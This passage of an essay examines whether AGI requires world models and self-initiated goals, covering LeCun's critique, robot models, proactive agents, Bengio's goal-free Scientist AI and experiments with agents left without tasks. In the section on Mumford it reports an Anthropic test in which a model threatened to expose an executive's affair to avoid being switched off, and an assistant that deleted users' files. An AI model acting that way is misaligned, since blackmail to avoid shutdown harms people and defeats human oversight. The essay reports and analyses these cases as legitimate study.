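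The taxi study also helps answer Alfredo Vannacci's letter to *Nature*, a reply to Chen and colleagues. *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026) argues that the statistical optimisation of token prediction is enough to explain what language models do, so nobody needs to credit them with understanding. To establish AGI, Vannacci would require behaviour that this mechanism couldn't fully explain. But token prediction is the task developers train a network to do, and the network may do it in many ways. Beckmann and colleagues' network also predicts tokens, and the best explanation of its turns includes a map. Vannacci's requirement also seems too strict, because a complete account of how neurons work wouldn't show that people lacked intelligence.

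These experiments used small networks that learned one game or one city, so they provide little direct evidence about current general-purpose models. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Michael Lepori and others, who found that language models can build a representation from their context and then fail to use it. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also reports mixed evidence. Language models represent things like game positions and geographical coordinates, but they often fail to track a situation through many steps.

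Developers can also train a language model directly as a simulator. *Qwen-AgentWorld* introduces one that predicts how a software environment will respond to an agent's action. Another agent can use it as a separate simulator, or a single model can learn both to predict and to act. In text environments, a language model can therefore be the kind of component LeCun wants, though he is mainly concerned with the physical world.

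### LeCun's case against learning from text

LeCun thinks that a system can't learn enough about the physical world by predicting text. He left Meta in 2025 to found a company that develops world models, so he has a commercial interest in the claim, but he had already argued for it for years.

LeCun's case is partly about the quantity of data. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he estimated that a large language model learns from about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person more than 100,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, around fifty times as much as the model gets from text. He adds that people rarely write down what everyone learns by looking and touching, such as what happens when someone tilts a full cup.

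He also argues that a system which produces one token at a time will drift away from good answers. If each token has an independent 1 per cent chance of being a serious mistake, only 37 per cent of hundred-token answers will contain none. He proposes instead a system that learns from video and plans before it acts. It would predict a more abstract description of the scene rather than every pixel, because details such as the movement of leaves are unpredictable and mostly irrelevant.

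The byte comparison is weak. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so most of the child's 10¹⁵ bytes repeat what came before. A child who is blind from birth receives almost none of them and still develops general intelligence. But that child still touches things, moves around and learns what works, so the example doesn't refute LeCun's broader point about physical experience. The argument about drift depends on mistakes being permanent, but the taxi network recovers from many of its mistakes, and a model that checks its work can recover from others.

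In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell complains instead that world models are being presented as a new idea, when AI has used them since the 1950s. He compares this to suggesting that mathematics might be useful in physics, which also supports the view that world models are important.

Robots provide evidence for both sides. In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, which follows LeCun's design. It learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. To move an object, it predicts the results of possible actions and chooses those that should bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 per cent when robots picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings. This supports LeCun's claim that a system can learn a useful simulator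 mostly by watching.

Google DeepMind's RT-2 showed in 2023 that what a model learns from the web can help guide a robot's actions. Its developers took a model trained on text and images and trained it further to produce robot movements as tokens, with no separate simulator. Asked to pick up the extinct animal, the robot chose a toy dinosaur, although its robot training hadn't covered the idea of extinction. However, choosing the right toy requires much less knowledge of physics than catching it would.

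Video alone doesn't guarantee an understanding of physics either. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Bingyi Kang and others trained video generators on simulated moving and colliding objects. The generators predicted familiar kinds of motion almost perfectly. When speeds or sizes fell outside the training range, they tended to imitate the nearest training example instead of following the laws of motion, and using larger generators didn't solve the problem. LeCun could cite this as support for his objection to predicting pixels. Vafa also found this weakness in the network trained on orbits, which suggests that learning from video instead of text isn't enough by itself.

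The two approaches are also becoming harder to separate. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* describes "world-action models", in which predicting the world and choosing actions are no longer clearly distinct, and leading language models now learn from images as well as text. If such a model learns to handle objects well, it will be difficult to say whether its success supports LeCun's claims about world models or undermines his claims about language models.

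How much physical knowledge an AGI needs depends on the work it must do. An accountant can do most of the job with a good model of invoices, deadlines and clients, but a nurse has to predict what will happen when a weak patient tries to stand. Chen and colleagues point out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that nobody thought him less intelligent for it. At Daily Nous, Will Conner objected that Hawking still had a body. Hawking had also moved normally for about twenty years before his illness, so his case shows that a person can do brilliant work without much movement, but not that anyone could learn about the physical world without it.

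## Whether intelligence requires acting on one's own initiative

A language model usually works on tasks that someone else has chosen. Some critics think this matters more to general intelligence than its lack of a body, because even a young child starts things without being told to. Stephen Hawking could barely move for most of his career, but he chose which physics problems to work on.

### From answering questions to choosing goals

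Initiative comes in degrees, and people who disagree about whether AI has it often have different degrees in mind. The table orders these degrees by how much the system decides for itself, using the company's unpaid invoices as an example. A subgoal is a goal the system pursues because it helps achieve another goal, and a final goal is one it pursues for its own sake.

| What the system decides | With the company's invoices | Examples from 2026 |
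|---|---|---|
| Only what to answer | Lists the overdue invoices when the manager asks | A chatbot without tools |
| The steps towards a goal someone gave it | Told to get the invoices paid, works out which records to search and whom to write to | Coding agents |
| When to start, by a rule someone gave it | Checks every morning, or whenever a bill arrives | Assistants that watch prices and inboxes |
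| Subgoals that nobody specified | Notices that most late payments wait for one person's approval, and drafts a new procedure | Proactive assistants, to some extent |
| Its own final goals | Leaves the invoices to study the history of bookkeeping for its own sake | No product |

Early in 2026, Chen and colleagues wrote that even coding agents "typically act only when a user triggers a task" (quoted at Daily Nous). By autumn, several companies offered assistants that start work by themselves. According to Fox News' *8 seriously annoying tasks you can hand off to an AI agent* (2026), ChatGPT Work, Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark can monitor flight prices, sort an inbox and track deadlines. An assistant that reports a cheaper flight acts without a new request, but only because its user has already told it to watch the price.

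At the end of September, OpenAI introduced Dots, agents that run in the cloud and "act for you without being asked" (Daily Tech News Show, *Should We Trust Proactive Agents?*). Three weeks later, Anthropic revealed a rival, Claude Duet, though it wasn't yet widely available (Schoon, 2026, *Claude Duet is Anthropic's proactive AI agent*). Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, reported that Muse was still at the top of the App Store six weeks after its launch. He added that most people "still have absolutely no idea what to do with" such assistants, which is a good commercial reason to build ones that find their own work.

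Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely, "deciding how and when to act across many sessions", though the customer still decides what the work is for.

Even deciding when to act can take judgement. An's *When Should the Agent Speak?* surveys research on this and organises it around one rule: an assistant should act unprompted only if the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm of interrupting. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a new bill is a duplicate, and catching a duplicate would save the manager 20 minutes. The expected benefit of mentioning it is 6 minutes, so the assistant should speak up if she would lose 2 minutes to the interruption, but wait if she is in a meeting and would lose 10. An points out that researchers have not agreed on a measure of success from which a general assistant could learn this. For now, somebody has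 to tell it how much harm an interruption does, so it decides when to act by applying other people's values.

Sophia set its own tasks, but these were subgoals that served its researchers' aim. No current product clearly forms its own final goals, and few customers would pay for one that did.

### The oracle argument

Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't form independent goals, but argue that intelligence doesn't require initiative. They give the example of an oracle that starts nothing and speaks only when someone consults it. If it answered every question accurately, they contend, it would still be intelligent.

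Tim Maudlin's unintelligent look-up table is a problem for the first step, but Chen and colleagues need only one possible oracle to be intelligent. The oracle could instead be a doctor who reasons her way to each answer and sits idle the rest of the time, and she would clearly be intelligent.

The claim that an oracle starts nothing is less secure. If someone asks the doctor how to cure a new disease, she has to set subgoals that the person didn't mention, deciding what to find out first, which results to check and when to abandon an idea. An oracle doesn't need final goals of its own or to start work unprompted, but it must be able to set subgoals unless it already has every answer stored. Language models set subgoals whenever they break a problem into parts.

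Will Conner suggested that perhaps anything generally intelligent must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, "form new goals in response to novel situations", and pursue those goals adaptively. This requirement might rule out the oracle. Conner says he isn't an expert and offers this only as a plausible idea. He thinks that if it is right, language models can't be generally intelligent even in principle.

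Conner's conclusion depends on what forming a goal involves. Suppose a flood closes the office and someone asks a language model what the company should try to achieve this week. It replies that the staff should rescue the paper records and then arrange to work from home. The model has proposed new goals in a new situation, so it can meet Conner's requirement if he requires only the ability. If the model must do this unasked, a timer that sends it the same question every hour would be enough, and it would be odd if adding a timer could give a system general intelligence. He may mean final goals, but a nurse who pursues the same final goal all her life, the health of her patients, and adapts to every emergency is surely intelligent enough.

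Chen and colleagues say that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but isn't part of what intelligence is. Conner replies that something can be necessary for intelligence without being part of it, as oxygen is for human thought. That is correct, but a critic still has to explain why a machine couldn't think without initiative.

Daniel Story's objection to their definition is harder to answer. He says that an alien without a body might be intelligent, but it wouldn't be AGI if AGI means doing almost every cognitive task that humans do. The same reasoning applies to initiative. Noticing that something needs doing and deciding whether it is worth doing are cognitive tasks that humans do, so an oracle could be intelligent and still not be AGI on this definition.

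The word "almost" allows Chen and colleagues some exceptions, but how much it can cover depends on the work. A translator receives texts from clients and can wait for the next one. A head teacher or a research director is paid largely to find problems that nobody has pointed out. A product can come closer to doing this than an oracle can, since its harness can prompt the model every hour to look for problems, though the model would still have to find the right ones.

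Some patients come close to being human oracles. In the 1980s the neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described people with damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, who did almost nothing if left alone and reported that their minds were empty. They could respond well when given a question or a task, and some scored normally on intelligence tests. Like H.M., they had developed their intelligence before the damage, so their cases can't show that anyone could become intelligent without initiative. But they are good evidence that a person can lose most of their initiative and still reason well when prompted.

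### Mumford's missing frontal lobe

David Mumford, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who later studied computer vision, expects agency to take much more than a timer. *AIs and Humans with Agency* (Mumford, 2026) defines agency as the power to act in the real world, which at work includes planning with other people and understanding what they want. Humans take about 20 years to develop it. At four or five, children start to understand that other people have minds of their own, remember past events in sequence and imagine future ones. In adolescence, they start to make complex plans, with alternatives in case something goes wrong.

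Mumford connects these stages to the growth of myelin, the insulation around the brain's long-distance fibres. Many of these fibres link areas at the back of the brain, which process the senses and model the surroundings, to the frontal lobe, which handles movement and planning. He compares a language model to the back of the brain and thinks it has no equivalent of the frontal lobe.

His evidence comes from systems that people have already allowed to act. OpenClaw, a personal assistant with access to all of a user's devices, sometimes deleted important files or answered emails in the wrong tone. Anthropic put a model in charge of an office vending machine, and an employee jokingly asked it for a one-inch cube of tungsten. The model ordered a supply of cubes, which didn't sell, and ran out of money. In another Anthropic experiment, a model working as an office assistant learned from emails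 that the chief executive was having an affair and planned to switch it off. It threatened to reveal the affair.

These failures of judgement count against Mumford's statement that language models haven't made decisions affecting the real world. The office assistant chose blackmail as a subgoal without being told to, showing more initiative than its employer would have wanted. Mumford's comparison with the brain also fits poorly with Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which required planning in unfamiliar games. His case is stronger for social skills, which those games don't test.

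Mumford proposes an architecture named after Shesha, a many-headed serpent in Hindu mythology. One language model would serve as the body, and each head would be an agent trained to plan and act in one workplace. Each agent would start as an apprentice, learn its colleagues' jobs and personalities, and remember its mistakes. Training data would be a problem, since a program can't learn office politics by playing against itself, the way it can learn chess. Mumford wonders whether novels could help. Most of what he asks for is memory and learning on the job. An agent wouldn't gain either just by acting on its own initiative, though one that had both could use initiative well.

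### A scientist without goals

If intelligence doesn't require initiative, it should be possible to build a highly intelligent system that has none. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build one for safety reasons. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions available to a system) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would be highly intelligent but have few affordances and no goals.

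Bengio and colleagues propose a system with two parts: a world model that would generate theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. The system would keep nothing from one query to the next, so the same query would always give the same result. They leave out persistent state because they think a system needs it to pursue a goal over time. They aim to build a very capable machine without several of the things that critics say language models must acquire.

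The training method is also supposed to keep the system from developing goals. A forecaster rewarded whenever its forecasts come true might learn to make self-fulfilling ones, such as announcing that a bank will fail. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore says that training must give the system no information about the consequences of its predictions. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, adds that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so one is unlikely to arise by accident. This argument is weak by itself, because training already produces networks that can hold a conversation, which are also a tiny share of all possible networks.

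Science also needs experiments, and the 2025 proposal has the system suggest them while people carry them out. It would favour those with a high expected information gain, the amount by which a result should reduce uncertainty about which theory is right:

information gain = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the result

Suppose two theories are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. A test that comes out positive 90 per cent of the time under one theory and 10 per cent under the other would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. With 60 and 40 per cent, the gain would be only 0.03 bits, so the system would favour the first test. The calculation does not depend on which theory the scientists hope is true.

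In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one reader objected that if people act on the system's advice in any way, "then it's an agent". Another observed that a program which only rates chess moves becomes a player once someone labels its outputs as moves. A defender replied that an agent chooses its outputs for their effects, while an oracle's outputs depend only on something like truth.

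Suppose an engineer will close a bridge if a system reports a risk of collapse above 5 per cent, and the system's true estimate is 6 per cent. An agent with the goal of keeping the bridge open would report 4 per cent, but a pure predictor would report 6 whatever the engineer planned to do. So a system doesn't become an agent just because people act on its advice. The chess example still shows that people can build an agent around a predictor, as they do when they put a language model in a harness.

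Choosing experiments is a harder case for Bengio and colleagues. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, and a program trained to select informative experiments seems to prefer less uncertainty to more. By their definition this is a goal, though a modest one, and the program can't carry out the experiments itself.

Fornasiere and colleagues avoid the difficulty in their later description. Their Scientist AI performs no experiments and doesn't seek evidence beyond what it has. If two theories fit the data equally well, it averages their predictions. This makes it more plausible that the system has no goals, but people must decide which uncertainties are worth resolving. Bennett defines AGI as an artificial scientist, and this system would fall well short of that.

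Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, published a mathematical framework for the predictor in July 2026 (*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*). The full system is still under development, so it can't yet show that great intelligence is possible without goals. Bengio also doesn't think such a system would match people in every way. He writes in *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* that, aside from control of a body, agentic ability "may be the most significant gap that remains to human-level intelligence". He separates understanding from agency but counts both as part of what humans can do, which agrees with Story's point about the definition.

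### Eighteen runs without a task

Current models can at least be given the freedom to choose what to do. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each without giving them a task. Each run had ten cycles. After each response, the harness returned the text to the model as a private note and called the model again. The model could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly and never started a conversation.

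In seven runs, the agent set itself a project. One run of OpenAI's o3 started with ant colonies and proposed an algorithm in which simulated ants mark bad routes with "negative pheromones". The agent wrote a program to test the idea but could not run it, so it worked through the code and found four bugs. In four other runs, the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent, for example, predicted its own first action in the next cycle and got it wrong. In the remaining seven, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature. No agent asked for more abilities or tried to keep going after the session ended.

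The models were therefore able to choose topics and pursue them for several cycles. But Szeider told each one that it was an autonomous agent "designed for continuous exploration" and that it must "proactively choose what to explore", so a model would do this just by following instructions. Szeider didn't vary these instructions, so the runs can't show how much the choices depended on them.

Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation for what the agents did. That writing contains a lot of speculation about minds and machines, which a model may imitate when told it is an autonomous agent. Developers also train models to complete tasks, which could explain why some invent a task when they have none.

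The results fit this explanation, because the choice depended heavily on the model. All six runs with OpenAI's models produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Shuffling the 18 results at random would give all six OpenAI runs projects only about once in 2,650 shuffles. But the repeated runs weren't fully independent evidence, because Szeider used low temperature settings, which make a model's choice of tokens less random and so tend to make its runs similar. Grok 4, xAI's model, still did something different in each of its three runs, though, with the temperature at zero.

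### Where human goals come from

If a goal is self-initiated only when nothing outside the agent caused it, no human has ever had a self-initiated goal. Evolution gave people hunger and curiosity, and parents, schools and friends supplied many of their other goals. The office manager goes to work because her alarm rings and the rent is due. So the fact that these projects came from training and a prompt isn't enough to show that they weren't the models' own.

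Antikythera's *Ourselves*, a chapter by Agüera y Arcas, rejects the idea, which some people may hold, that the brain contains a central self that initiates actions and that machines lack one. He argues that disconnecting such a self should "turn the lights out", but this doesn't happen when people lose a good part of the frontal association cortex.

A fairer standard would consider what an agent does with its goals. Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when a person does something for its own sake, like a child who builds a tower that nobody asked for. Engineers have given some programs a simple form of this. The program predicts what it will see next and receives a reward that grows with its error:

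reward = η × (what it saw − what it predicted)²

Here η (eta) is a fixed number that sets the size of the reward. Familiar places are easy to predict and bring little reward, so the program looks for new ones. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues trained a program this way on the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, without rewarding it for points or progress, and it learned to get through about 30 per cent of the first level. One weakness of the method is that random noise is always unpredictable, so a program exploring a maze may stop to watch a television that shows random pictures, whereas a child would soon get bored.

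A programmer wrote that drive in a single line, but the child didn't choose her curiosity either. Evolution produced it, and we still call the tower her own project. The more important difference is that people can reconsider the goals they started with. Someone who grew up expecting to study medicine may discover that she dislikes it, weigh that against her parents' hopes and become a carpenter.

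Testers could look for the same ability in a machine by letting an agent choose a project, rewording its instructions in ways that shouldn't matter, and then giving it good and bad reasons to stop. An agent that has its own goals in the way people do should ignore the rewording and the bad reasons but respond to the good ones. One of Szeider's Opus agents changed direction after the operator challenged an analogy it had drawn with a mathematical theorem. But ten cycles with one set of instructions are too few to distinguish a lasting aim from a model continuing the text in its context.
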